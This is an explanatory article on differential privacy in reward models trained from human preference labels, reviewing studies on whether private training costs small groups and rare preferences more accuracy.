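# Differential privacy and the preferences of minority annotators

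## What does differential privacy limit, and why apply it to human feedback?

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one person's data can change the result of a computation. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues defined it in 2006, and it has become the standard way to reason about privacy when a statistic or trained model is released but the data behind it should stay private. The guarantee requires some randomness, so a procedure usually caps the size of each person's contribution and then adds enough random noise to hide a contribution of the maximum size.

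Researchers have recently begun to apply differential privacy to human feedback. Companies that build chatbots pay annotators to read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The company uses many such choices to fit a reward model, a program that scores answers, and then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. An annotator's choices can reveal what she thinks about religion, sex or politics, so there is an obvious reason to hide them. But those choices are also her only say in how the chatbot behaves, and limiting what others can infer from them also limits how much they can influence the chatbot. This might matter for a view that few annotators hold, though it hardly matters for one that thousands share.

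### The guarantee

Take a randomised procedure M, say the training of a reward model, and two datasets D and D′ that are identical except for one person's data. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta .$$

The privacy budget, ε, limits how much one person's data can change the probability of an outcome. One person's data can multiply that probability by at most about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, about 2.7 at ε = 1, and about 2,981 at ε = 8. Suppose a reward model trained without the labels of one annotator, Maria, would rank a certain answer first with probability 10%. Her labels can raise this to at most 11% at ε = 0.1 and 27% at ε = 1. At ε = 8 the bound is far above 100%, so the guarantee limits only outcomes that were very improbable to begin with. For example, a one-in-a-million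 outcome can become at most a three-in-a-thousand one. These are upper limits, and a model trained at ε = 8 may depend on Maria's labels much less than the limit allows, but ε alone is not enough to tell how much less.

The parameter δ allows for rare failures of the bound. It has to be far smaller than one divided by the number of people in the data, because otherwise a procedure could satisfy the definition while publishing the complete records of a few randomly chosen people.

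Privacy losses add up across computations on the same data, so two computations with ε = 1 each have a combined ε of at most 2. Later use of a private result doesn't weaken the guarantee, as long as nobody goes back to the data. A company that trains its reward model privately can therefore train a chatbot against that model with no further loss of privacy for the annotators.

Differential privacy does not prevent people from learning facts about a population. From a study that links smoking to cancer, an insurer can infer something about every smoker, including those who never took part, and this is not a breach under differential privacy's definition. Similarly, a reward model trained with differential privacy may learn that most annotators like short answers, and anyone who knows this may guess that a particular annotator does too.

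### Noise on a label and noise on a total

Warner proposed randomised response in 1965, four decades before differential privacy was defined. Social scientists used it to ask about embarrassing or illegal behaviour. A coin toss that only the respondent sees decides whether she answers truthfully, so no single answer incriminates anyone. In *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2024) apply it to the label an annotator gives to a pair of answers. The randomiser reports the true label with probability $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$ and the opposite label otherwise.

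At ε = 1, the probability of keeping a label is 0.731 and the probability of flipping it is 0.269. The company therefore receives "A" with probability 0.731 if Maria prefers answer A, and with probability 0.269 if she prefers B. The ratio of these probabilities is e¹ ≈ 2.718, so the definition holds with δ = 0.

Anyone who knows the flipping probability can correct for it on average. If 300 of 1,000 annotators prefer A, the expected number of As after the flips is 300 × 0.731 + 700 × 0.269, or about 408. Subtracting the 269 As that flipping would produce if nobody preferred A, then dividing by 0.462 (the difference between 0.731 and 0.269), gives 300 again, up to rounding. The corrected estimate still has chance error, with a standard deviation of about 30 people.

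A trusted party that holds the true labels can do much better, because it can count the 300 and add noise once, to the total. The amount of noise depends on the count's sensitivity, which is the most that one person's data can change it. If every annotator votes once, the sensitivity is 1. Adding noise from a Laplace distribution (symmetric, with a sharp peak at zero) satisfies the definition if the distribution's scale is the sensitivity divided by ε. At ε = 1, the published count is then off by one person on average, however many annotators took part. If each annotator could vote 50 times, the sensitivity would be 50, and so would the average error.

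Researchers speak of the central model when a trusted party holds the raw labels, and of the local model when the randomisation happens before a label leaves the annotator. Chowdhury and colleagues proved that the gap between them carries over to reward models, at least to linear ones. With n labels and d parameters, privacy in the local model adds an estimation error of order $\frac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\sqrt{d/n}$. In the central model the added error shrinks like 1/(εn), that is, with the number of labels itself instead of its square root. Their upper bound for randomised response also contains a simple multiplier on the error, $(e^{\varepsilon}+1)/(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$, which gives a feel for the three budgets:

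| ε | Largest change in a probability | Chance of keeping a label | Multiplier on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | × 1.105 | 52.5% | 20.0 |
| 1 | × 2.718 | 73.1% | 2.16 |
| 8 | × 2,981 | 99.97% | 1.001 |

The error otherwise falls with the square root of n, so with a multiplier of 20 a company needs about 400 times as many labels to get back to the same bound.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

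A reward model r gives a score r(x, a) to an answer a to the prompt x. Annotators supply only choices, never scores, and the Bradley-Terry model connects the two. It sets the probability that an annotator prefers a to b at

$$\Pr(a\succ b\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,a)}}{e^{r(x,a)}+e^{r(x,b)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,a)-r(x,b))}} .$$

Equal scores predict an even split, a lead of one point predicts that 73% choose a, and a lead of three points predicts 95%. These predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding five points to every score would not change them.

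Training adjusts the parameters to make the observed choices as probable as possible, by maximising the sum, over all comparisons, of the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the annotator's choice. If 100 annotators judge one pair and 80 of them choose a, the best-fitting lead is ln(80/20), about 1.39 points. A real model cannot fit each pair's lead separately, because the same parameters score all answers. In the linear version that Chowdhury and colleagues study, a pretrained language model turns each prompt and answer into a list of numerical features. The reward is a weighted sum of those features, and training sets only the weights.

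Training adjusts the model by following gradients. The gradient of a comparison is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that gives the direction and size of the change needed to fit that comparison better. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, its size is proportional to the probability that the model gave to the rejected answer. The gradient is therefore scaled by 0.1 if the model gave the chosen answer a 90% probability, and by 0.9 if it gave that answer only 10%.

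### One step of DP-SGD

Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, draws a small batch of examples, averages their gradients and moves the parameters a short way against the average. A gradient has no natural maximum length, so a single odd example could move the model arbitrarily far and no fixed amount of noise would hide it. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) introduced the repair that most private training now uses, DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent). In the notation of *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), a recent paper on verifying that a company really ran it, each gradient g in the batch B becomes

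$$\bar g = g\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g\rVert}\right),$$

and the parameters θ move to

$$\theta-\eta\cdot\frac{1}{|B|}\Big(\sum \bar g+z\Big),\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2 I).$$

C is the clipping bound, σ is the noise multiplier, η is the learning rate, and z is a draw of Gaussian noise. Clipping shortens any gradient longer than C to length C without changing its direction.

Suppose a reward model has two parameters, both at 1.00, and trains on a batch of four comparisons with C = 1. The gradients are (0.6, 0), (0.4, 0.3), (0.8, 0) and (−3, 4), with lengths 0.6, 0.5, 0.8 and 5. DP-SGD leaves the first three unchanged and divides the fourth by five, which gives (−0.6, 0.8). The sum is (1.2, 1.1). With σ = 0.8, the noise on each coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.8. If the draw is (0.4, −0.3), the noisy sum is (1.6, 0.8). Dividing by four gives (0.4, 0.2), and at a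 learning rate of 0.1 the parameters end at (0.96, 0.98). Ordinary training would have averaged the raw gradients to (−0.3, 1.075) and ended at (1.03, 0.89), with the first parameter rising instead of falling because the long gradient outweighed the other three.

*How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, stresses that each example's gradient must be clipped before the gradients are averaged. Many engineers clip the averaged gradient to keep ordinary training stable, but this does not limit how much one example contributes to the average. The guide also explains that the noise grows with C because it has to mask the largest contribution that clipping allows. Raising C therefore keeps more of the long gradients but adds more noise to the whole average.

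Batches of four are unrealistically small, and noise matters less in larger ones. If 256 gradients point roughly the same way, their sum can approach 256 while the noise stays at 0.8. Training also takes many steps. Each step uses some of the privacy budget, and a procedure called a privacy accountant tracks the total. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) trained a classifier of handwritten digits with σ = 0.8, C = 1 and batches of 256 for 60 passes over some 55,000 images. Using a privacy accountant, they calculated ε = 6.23 at δ = 10⁻⁶ for the full training run of more than 12,000 steps.

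### One label, one record or one annotator

The definition compares datasets that differ in "one person's data", and papers fill in this phrase in different ways. Let Maria supply 50 labels.

Chowdhury and colleagues protect one label at a time, so D and D′ differ in only one of Maria's 50 choices. The prompts and answers are treated as public, and they often do come from a public collection. At ε = 1 per label, changing all 50 choices can multiply the probability of an outcome by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, so an attitude that affects all her choices gets very little protection. Suppose that in each of her 50 pairs exactly one answer contains swearing, and she always picks the clean one. Randomised response leaves about 37 of her 50 labels unchanged. Someone who chose at random would pick the clean answer at least 37 times in fewer than one in a thousand tries, so an observer who sees the randomised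 labels can be fairly sure that she prefers clean answers, but can't be sure what she chose in any single pair.

Under record-level protection, the prompt, both answers and the label may all change together. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, argue for this protection because the text can reveal more than the choice. Their example is a prompt from a 35-year-old software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area who has early-onset Parkinson's disease and asks about changing medication. The prompt doesn't include his name, but these details together could identify him. Cho and Sun are concerned about the user who typed the prompt. For Maria, record-level protection still covers only one fiftieth of what she contributed.

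Only annotator-level protection covers a change to all 50 of Maria's records at once. One way to provide it is to divide the privacy budget among her labels. A total of ε = 1 leaves 0.02 for each label, at which randomised response keeps a label with probability 50.5%, close to a coin flip. With DP-SGD, it would be more sensible to add up Maria's gradients and clip the sum to length C, so that her 50 labels together can move the model no further than one label could when each was clipped separately. Two systems with the same stated ε = 1 can therefore differ this much in what they hide and in how much Maria's labels can influence the model.

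### Why limit an annotator's influence at all?

The privacy argument starts from attacks on trained models. Cho and Sun cite extraction attacks, which recover passages of training text, and membership inference, which tests whether particular data were in the training set. Both threaten the text of prompts and answers more directly than the labels. For labels, Chowdhury and colleagues argue more generally that an attacker who breaks into any stage of the pipeline could learn an annotator's personal preferences, and they point to reported breaches that included annotators' data. This worry is plausible but has less evidence behind it. It also favours the local model, because a break-in at a company that holds raw labels exposes them however much noise the company later adds to its gradients.

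The other argument has nothing to do with secrecy. Annotators might misreport their preferences in order to pull the model their way, and a limit on influence is also a limit on what they can gain by it. McSherry and Talwar made this connection in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2007). Let u(o) ≥ 0 be the value that a person attaches to outcome o. Her expected utility is the sum of u(o) Pr[o] over all outcomes. If she changes her report, each probability grows by a factor of at most e^ε, and so does the sum:

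$$\mathbb E[u(M(D_{\text{false}}))]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb E[u(M(D_{\text{true}}))].$$

This holds whatever she wants. The course notes *Differential Privacy in Game Theory and Mechanism Design* (2014) add the converse. If the inequality holds for every such u, it holds for the u that equals 1 on a set S and 0 elsewhere, which is the definition of differential privacy (with δ = 0), so privacy and resistance to manipulation are the same mathematical property here.

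How much differential privacy limits the gain from lying depends heavily on ε. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1 and Maria expects 0.3 if she is honest. Lying can then bring her at most 0.33 at ε = 0.1 and 0.82 at ε = 1, while at ε = 8 the bound exceeds the maximum of 1. Avigad (2008), in lecture slides also titled *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, gives the theorem in additive form, in which nobody gains more than e^ε − 1 by lying. That is 0.105 at ε = 0.1, but 1.72 at ε = 1, which is more than the whole scale. An ε like the digit classifier's 6.23 therefore gives almost no formal protection against strategic annotators, whatever its effect in practice. If privacy is label-level, someone who falsifies 50 labels can multiply their expected utility by up to e^(50ε), and the exponent grows in the same way with the number of colluding annotators.

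A strong guarantee also removes an annotator's motive to take care along with her motive to lie, because she benefits from the finished model almost equally whatever she reports. The bound covers only that benefit, so it doesn't limit what she can earn by clicking quickly.

### Privacy cost and disparate impact

Noise and clipping usually make a model less accurate. A group's accuracy loss is measured by comparing the private model with a non-private one trained on the same data. For a reward model, accuracy can mean the share of the group's held-out comparisons in which the model gives the higher score to the answer that the annotator chose. Suppose private training lowers accuracy from 75% to 73% for the majority and from 68% to 60% for a minority. The majority loses two points and the minority eight. The six-point difference is called the disparate impact, which here does not refer to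 the legal doctrine of the same name. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that small groups lost more accuracy in several tasks, and *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, lists amplifying existing biases among the drawbacks of DP-SGD.

In the invented example, the minority trailed by seven points before anyone added noise, so dropping the privacy guarantee would not remove that gap. The gap may come from having little data from the group, or from pooling, which means fitting one reward model to all annotators as if they shared one set of preferences.

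"Minority" can mean either an underrepresented group or a rare preference. An underrepresented group supplies a small share of the data, whatever its share of the population. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a model to tell positive from negative tweets, they used 60,000 tweets in Standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. The people who wrote those 1,000 tweets need not have held unusual opinions; the training data just contained little of their language. A rare preference is one that few annotators express, whether or not they have anything else in common. For example, 12 of 1,000 annotators, of all ages and backgrounds, might always prefer "I don't know" to a confident guess. A developer who checks accuracy by dialect would notice if the model failed writers of African-American English, but no breakdown by age, sex or dialect would identify those 12 annotators.

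## Do underrepresented groups lose more accuracy under private training?

Underrepresented groups often lose more accuracy under private training, but the results vary widely. Since 2019, researchers have compared private and non-private models on faces, tweets, census records, exam results, medical data and encyclopaedia articles. In most of these comparisons, at least one small group lost more accuracy than the majority. In some, the larger group lost more. Some researchers think poor tuning explains much of the difference. Nearly all of this work used classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, rather than reward models.

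### The original experiments

The claim comes from Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, who tested it on faces, tweets, wildlife photographs, Reddit posts and handwritten digits. They trained a classifier to tell men from women on 29,500 photographs of lighter-skinned people and 500 of darker-skinned people. Private training lowered accuracy more for the darker-skinned faces. This result has two weaknesses. All the lighter-skinned faces came from one collection of photographs and all the darker-skinned ones from another, so the groups may have differed in more than skin colour. The 5,000 test images had the same proportions as the training images, so only about 83 showed darker-skinned faces, and one extra mistake on these lowers their accuracy by 1.2 percentage points.

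Their other experiment on faces used 60,000 images drawn at random from one collection. The classifiers predicted age, and they compared accuracy across 72 combinations of age, gender and skin colour. The private model tended to be less accurate on groups with fewer images. Accuracy fell most for groups on which the non-private model already did badly, a pattern Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call "the poor get poorer".

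In the experiment on tweets, the private model with ε below 10 still lagged behind the non-private one after two days of training, so the researchers made the task easier by adding an emoji to 90% of the tweets. The emoji encoded both the dialect and the sentiment, so a model could classify most tweets by learning four emoji. Two of these appeared in about 27,000 Standard American English tweets each, and the other two in about 450 African-American English tweets each. All the models learned the Standard American English tweets almost perfectly, but the private models, at ε = 3.87 and ε = 8.99, did much worse than the non-private one on the African-American English tweets. This is good evidence about the effect of rarity, since the four emoji were about equally easy to learn and differed mainly in how often they appeared, but the use of emoji makes it weak evidence about how private models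 handle a dialect.

A classifier sorted 60,000 wildlife photographs into eight classes, ranging in size from 20,574 images of birds to 1,119 of ray-finned fish. At ε = 4.67, the private model was nearly as accurate as the non-private one on the large classes but clearly less accurate on the small ones. Reptiles were an exception, as both models did well on them even though the class was fairly small.

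The Reddit experiment is the closest to the annotators' situation because it limited each person's whole contribution rather than each example separately. About 80,000 users, averaging 247 posts each, jointly trained a model to predict the next word. In each round, 100 users each trained a copy of the model on their own posts and sent back the changes. A server then clipped each user's changes and added noise to the sum. The privacy guarantee was weak, with ε above 10. Overall accuracy hardly fell, from 18.3% of words predicted correctly by the non-private model to a little over 18% by the private ones.

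The effect of private training on individual users depended on their vocabulary. Accuracy fell for users with 500 to 1,000 different words, stayed about the same for users with large vocabularies, and rose considerably for users with very small ones. It rose for the last group because many of them posted mostly emoji and symbols, which the researchers had replaced with a single placeholder. The private models tended to predict very common words, including that placeholder. A private model can therefore keep its average accuracy while its predictions shift towards what most people write.

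### Later studies

*Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) reviews several later studies. Farrand and colleagues (2020) found an accuracy gap even when the groups differed only mildly in size and the privacy guarantee was loose. They also found that a very strict guarantee can narrow the gap, because the model then guesses almost at random and is about equally inaccurate for every group. Hansen and colleagues (2022) found gaps in one dataset of celebrity photographs, two of text and one of audio. They used a different measure of error for each kind of data, so the effect does not depend on a single measure.

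Suriyakumar and colleagues (2021) studied health care models that classified X-ray images or used patients' records over time to predict deaths. Accuracy fell more for small groups and for unusual cases, according to *SoK*, a survey of privacy and fairness by Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2023). The unusual cases are the closest parallel to rare preferences.

PATE is an alternative to DP-SGD in which the developer splits the private data among many "teacher" models, adds noise to their votes, and uses the noisy votes to label public data for a "student" model. Ferry and colleagues report that PATE also reduced accuracy more for some groups than for others, but that the differences were smaller than with DP-SGD at a similar level of privacy.

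When an agency adds noise to published statistics instead of to training, small groups sometimes gain. Ferry and colleagues describe a study of how officials would divide money among American school districts if they relied on noisy census data. Small districts often received too much and large ones too little. One cause is the rule that a published count can't be negative. If the true count is 0 and the noise has a Laplace distribution with scale 1, replacing negative results with 0 raises the average published count to 0.5. Such an error is trivial for a large district but can be a substantial share of a small one's count.

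The size of the gap varies widely even on one task. In the experiment on handwritten digits, researchers remove about nine tenths of the 8s and compare accuracy on 8s with accuracy on 2s. Xu, Du and Wu (2020) repeated it in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy*, and Demelius and colleagues also ran a version.

| Experiment | ε | Gap between 2s and 8s without privacy | Gap with privacy |
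|---|---|---|---|
| Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov | 6.23 | 2 points | 21 points |
| Xu and colleagues | 6.55 | 6 points | 67 points |
| Demelius and colleagues | 5 | 9 points | 33 points |

Privacy widened the gap in all three studies. But Xu and colleagues' private model recognised only 25% of the 8s, against 77% in the original experiment, although both used 500 training images of 8s and almost the same ε. A group's share of the data and the privacy budget are therefore not enough to predict how much accuracy the group will lose.

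### When the larger group loses more

Xu and colleagues also trained models to predict income from two sets of census records, Adult and Dutch, and compared men with women.

| Data | Group | Records | Accuracy without privacy | Accuracy with privacy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (ε = 3.1) | Men | 30,527 | 76.1% | 68.7% | 7.4 points |
| | Women | 14,695 | 91.2% | 88.4% | 2.8 points |
| Dutch (ε = 2.66) | Men | 30,273 | 80.1% | 64.8% | 15.3 points |
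| | Women | 30,147 | 77.4% | 72.8% | 4.7 points |

Women made up a third of the Adult records but lost less accuracy than men. In the Dutch data, the two groups were almost equal in size, yet men lost about three times as much accuracy as women, even though the non-private model was more accurate for men. So a group can lose more accuracy even if it isn't smaller and didn't start with lower accuracy. Xu and colleagues noticed that the group with the greater loss always had larger gradients, which may help explain the difference.

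Demelius and colleagues, who also used the Adult data, report that about 31% of the men in it and 12% of the women earn more than $50,000. A classifier that puts everyone in the lower income band would therefore be right for 69% of men and 88% of women. Xu and colleagues' private model did about as well, scoring 68.7% and 88.4%. If it did put almost everyone in the lower band, it misclassified nearly all the women with high incomes. Because these women are a small part of an already small group, the average loss of 2.8 points for women would hide those errors.

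This suggests that accuracy can be a misleading measure when one outcome is much more common than the other. The counterexample still holds, because men did lose more accuracy than women.

### Which measure of fairness?

Demelius and colleagues compared several measures on six datasets at ε = 5. Their models predicted income from the Adult records, bar exam results for law students, re-arrest for defendants, employment for respondents to an American survey, gender from photographs of celebrities, and digits from handwriting. They compared men with women in the first three datasets. The smaller group was people with a vision difficulty in the survey (2%) and people wearing glasses among the celebrities (7%). For the digits, they again compared 8s with 2s.

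They calculated the gap between the groups in each of these measures:

- **Accuracy**, the share of correct predictions.
- **AUC-ROC**, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random positive case than to a random negative one. A model that guesses scores 0.5.
- **AUC-PR**, which summarises how many of the model's positive predictions are correct as it finds more and more of the positive cases.
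- **Acceptance rate**, the share of people for whom the model predicts the positive outcome.
- **Error rates**, both for positive cases that the model misses and for negative cases that it wrongly flags. The researchers took the larger of the two gaps, a measure known as the equalized odds difference.
- **Precision**, the share of positive predictions that are correct.

Overall performance fell on all six datasets. The gap in accuracy widened significantly on Adult, re-arrest, celebrities and digits. The gap in AUC-ROC also widened on the last three of these and on the employment survey. The gap in AUC-PR widened on every dataset except Adult. Demelius and colleagues didn't correct their significance tests for the large number of comparisons, so a few of these findings may be due to chance.

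In the employment survey, people with a vision difficulty were a tiny group, yet their accuracy gap fell from 0.8 to 0.5 points under private training. The equalized odds difference, however, grew from 42 to 48 points. A developer who checked only accuracy would conclude that privacy had done this group no particular harm.

In the re-arrest data, one measure is misleading in the other direction, because it makes the private model look much fairer. Without privacy, the rates at which the model predicted re-arrest for men and women differed by 26 points. With privacy, and with settings carried over from the non-private model, they differed by 5 points. But overall accuracy fell from 65% to 55%, close to the 52% that a model would score by predicting that nobody is re-arrested, and the gap in accuracy more than doubled. The difference in prediction rates shrank mainly because the private model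 almost never predicted re-arrest for anyone.

A significant effect on fairness does not always disadvantage the smaller group. On the Adult data, Demelius and colleagues found that privacy widened the accuracy gap between women and men from 11.3 to 12.0 points. If their model was more accurate for women, as Xu and colleagues' was, the wider gap would mean that men, the majority, lost more accuracy.

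For a reward model, the share of comparisons it predicts correctly is a more natural measure, and it avoids one of these problems. If the developer shuffles the order of the two answers, a model that always picks the first one will be right about half the time for every group. But this measure can hide how poorly a model predicts a minority's distinct preferences. Suppose a minority agrees with the majority on 90% of pairs. A model that predicts the majority's choices perfectly and ignores the minority's would still score 90% for the minority. A fall from 93% to 90% could mean that the model has lost almost a third of what distinguished the group's preferences. Reporting accuracy separately on the pairs where the groups disagree would be more informative.

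No private training method can guarantee that there will never be a gap, whichever measure is used. Ferry and colleagues summarise a proof of this for differential privacy with δ = 0. If a private procedure can produce a certain model from one dataset, it can produce the same model from any other, because changing the records one by one never reduces a positive probability to zero. If the procedure also guarantees fairness on its training data, every model it can produce must be fair on every possible dataset, and such a model has to give everyone the same prediction. The proof does not show that gaps have to be large, and Ferry and colleagues also describe private methods that are approximately fair with high probability.

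### Does better tuning close the gap?

Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate and batch size. Values that work well for ordinary training may work badly for private training. In *An Empirical Analysis of Fairness Notions under Differential Privacy*, De Oliveira and colleagues (2023) pointed out that earlier researchers had usually tuned these settings for the non-private model and reused them for the private one. They compared a tuned non-private model, a private model with the same settings, and a private model tuned separately. They concluded that private training need not widen the gaps between groups if the developer tunes the private model directly.

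The accuracy gap between groups in the early experiments may be partly the result of poorly chosen training settings. For the wildlife photographs, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov completed a full private training run with only one combination of settings, because each run took about four days.

Demelius and colleagues reanalysed de Oliveira and colleagues' results and found less support for the conclusion than there had seemed to be. De Oliveira and colleagues had measured AUC-ROC instead of accuracy. With reused settings, private training had significantly widened the gap in AUC-ROC on only two of their five datasets. Tuning removed the extra gap on one of these, a set of American income records, but not on the other, Adult. With so few widened gaps, the results could not show much about whether tuning removes them.

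Demelius and colleagues then ran their own test on six datasets. They tried all 384 combinations of settings for the private model on three of them, and 150 random combinations on the other three. The table gives overall accuracy for five of the six datasets, with the accuracy gap between the groups in brackets.

| Data (smaller group) | Non-private, tuned | Private, reused settings | Private, tuned |
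|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (women, 32%) | 85.6% (11.3) | 84.9% (12.0) | 85.3% (11.8) |
| Re-arrest (women, 18%) | 65.3% (4.9) | 54.6% (11.5) | 64.8% (2.7) |
| Employment (vision difficulty, 2%) | 83.3% (0.8) | 83.2% (0.5) | 83.3% (0.7) |
| Celebrities (glasses, 7%) | 96.1% (5.4) | 93.8% (9.1) | 94.4% (9.3) |
| Digits (8s, 0.9%) | 97.8% (8.8) | 89.8% (33.4) | 91.9% (36.3) |

On the bar exam data, the sixth dataset, private training with reused settings lowered overall accuracy by 3.5 points but left the accuracy gap almost unchanged, at about 2 points.

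Tuning improved overall accuracy on every dataset, but it removed the extra gap in accuracy only for re-arrest, where the model with reused settings had hardly worked. The gap stayed as wide as before for celebrities and digits, the two datasets on which privacy had most clearly hurt a small group.

De Oliveira and colleagues were still right that bad settings can create a gap. On the employment data, Demelius and colleagues tried three clipping bounds and reused the other settings. The best bound gave 83.2% accuracy and a 0.5-point gap, while the worst gave 66.3% and 8.8 points. An experiment with only the worst bound would have found a serious disparity that a better choice avoids. Demelius and colleagues also found that, among the more accurate private models, those with similar accuracy usually had similar gaps. Choosing settings by the private model's own accuracy was therefore more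 reliable than reusing old ones, though it didn't reduce the gap to the non-private level.

Tuning also uses up privacy budget, because every trial run reads the same data. If the budgets are simply added, 384 runs at ε = 5 have a combined ε of 1,920. Private selection methods have much tighter bounds, and Demelius and colleagues cite work suggesting that tuning leaks little in practice. But their ε = 5 covers only a single run, not the search. If the same budget had to cover the search, less would be left for training, so the tuned models in the table are probably somewhat better than a developer could achieve within that limit.

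### Does pre-training close the gap?

Another reply is that the early models were too weak. Berrada and colleagues (2023) reported only small gaps for private image classifiers that started from strong pre-trained models. In principle, a model that has already learned from public images what faces or animals look like has less to learn from the private data, so clipping and noise should do less damage.

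The experiments by Demelius and colleagues can't settle this question, because they used small networks with two or three main layers. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiments are more relevant. Their face and wildlife classifiers were pre-trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, yet private training still reduced accuracy more for the small groups. Stronger pre-training may well prevent this extra loss, at least for groups whose photographs resemble those in the public collection. The benefit should depend on whether the public data already contain the group's distinguishing features.

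### Social bias in a private language model

VaultGemma-1B is a one-billion-parameter language model that Google trained from scratch with DP-SGD at ε = 2. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu, 2026) compares it with two non-private Gemma models: Gemma-3-1B, which is the same size, and Gemma-2-2B, which has the same architecture but is about twice as large.

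One kind of test used pairs of sentences, one with a stereotype and one without, and measured how often the model assigned a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence. A rate of 50% would indicate no overall preference. On sentences that link occupations to gender, the rate was 50.3% for VaultGemma, 58.8% for Gemma-3-1B and 62.1% for Gemma-2-2B. On a broader set that covers race, religion, age, disability and other attributes, the rates were 58.0%, 63.0% and 64.3%, respectively.

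The pattern was less clear when the models wrote text. Tenorio and colleagues had another program rate how favourably each passage described a group. On one set of prompts, the difference in ratings between passages about white and Black people was 3.4 points for VaultGemma, against 4.3 and 5.0 for the others. But for men and women it was 2.4 points, against 0.9 and 2.0. The models also made predictions from tables and answered multiple-choice questions, but they mostly scored near chance, so these tests revealed little about bias.

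Tenorio and colleagues suggest that private training weakens stereotypes because the model memorises fewer associations between groups and attributes. But the privately trained model, VaultGemma, may also favour stereotypes less because it is a weaker language model. One of their benchmarks, StereoSet, also measures how often models prefer a meaningful sentence to an unrelated one. When choosing a follow-up sentence, VaultGemma did so 86.9% of the time, Gemma-3-1B 88.5% and Gemma-2-2B 90.3%, and their preference for stereotypes rose in the same order. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a non-private model with the same size, data and level of ability.

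Even a clear reduction in stereotypes would not show that a model stays accurate for small groups. A model could associate women less strongly with nursing and still understand a minority dialect less well. Srivastava and colleagues (2024), cited by Tenorio and colleagues, found that private fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on new data) can instead amplify stereotypes, because examples that contradict them lose influence. This is closer to the case of a minority annotator, whose labels are also rare exceptions to a common pattern.

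### Does privacy mainly remove rare facts?

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) studied factual errors and didn't compare groups of people. The advantage of studying facts is that researchers can control exactly how often each one appears in the training data.

They fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles that were not in its original training data. They then had it write articles on some of the same topics. An automatic method split each generated article into short claims and checked them against the real Wikipedia article. The table shows the average percentage of claims that were correct.

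| Topic | Before fine-tuning | Non-private fine-tuning | ε = 16 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent AI products and models | 32.9 | 37.7 | 33.8 | 31.6 |
| Science | 52.1 | 56.1 | 53.6 | 53.5 |

Fine-tuning without privacy added 4.8 points on the AI topics and 4.0 on the science topics. At ε = 8, privacy removed the whole gain on AI and about two thirds of the gain on science. The researchers think the difference comes from pre-training, because many of the scientific concepts existed when GPT-J's original training data were collected, but most of the AI products didn't. They also tested GPT-J on articles from its original training data and found no significant difference between private and non-private fine-tuning. Privacy thus most reduced the knowledge the model could get only from the private data.

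The automatic scores often differed from human judges' ratings of whether the source article supported a claim, but the judges reached the same overall result. In the better articles on AI, they found support for 54% of the non-private model's claims and 32% of the private model's at ε = 16.

To test the effect of frequency, Ramesh and colleagues invented 30 facts about fictional places and trained the smaller model GPT-2 on them. Each fact appeared between 1 and 60 times in each of 15 passes over the data. Without differential privacy, the pre-trained model learned even the facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, it learned only those that appeared 60 times per pass, and at ε = 13 and below, it learned none.

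With a weak privacy guarantee, the model learns common facts but not rare ones. As the guarantee gets stronger, more and more facts are too rare to learn, until the model learns nothing new. The gap between rare and common facts is therefore widest at intermediate privacy budgets, which fits Farrand and colleagues' finding that very strict privacy can make groups more equal by making the model bad for all of them. The exact thresholds probably don't carry over to other settings, because a larger dataset allows less noise per example for the same ε.

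VaultGemma, which was trained privately from the start, shows a similar pattern. On the science topics, 39.5% of its claims were correct, against 50.4% for Gemma-3-1B. This was no better than GPT-2 XL, which dates from 2019 and could not have seen the articles. On random Wikipedia articles, VaultGemma's accuracy was 22.0%, against 26.6% for Gemma-3-1B. The relative losses were about a fifth on science and a sixth on the random articles, so the damage was fairly widespread.

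Ramesh and colleagues stress that the private models generated false content in place of what they had failed to learn, rather than leaving it out. A reward model can't leave anything out either, because it has to score every answer. If it fails to learn a rare preference, it will probably rank the answers that preference concerns as the majority would.

### How strong is the evidence?

The evidence that underrepresented groups lose more accuracy is strongest for classifiers trained with DP-SGD when the group supplies less than about a tenth of the data. Even then, the answer can depend on the measure used, as it does in the employment survey. For groups that supply a third or half of the data, some results show a larger loss than for other groups and some show a smaller one. Good tuning is worth the effort because it improves the private model for most people and prevents some gaps between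 groups, but it has not reliably protected the smallest groups.

Pre-training seems more promising, but I expect it to help minority annotators unevenly if the results on facts carry over to preferences. A group that writes in a dialect well covered by public text may lose little accuracy. Annotators whose preference appears only in their own labels are more like GPT-J's new AI products, and private training is most likely to fail them.

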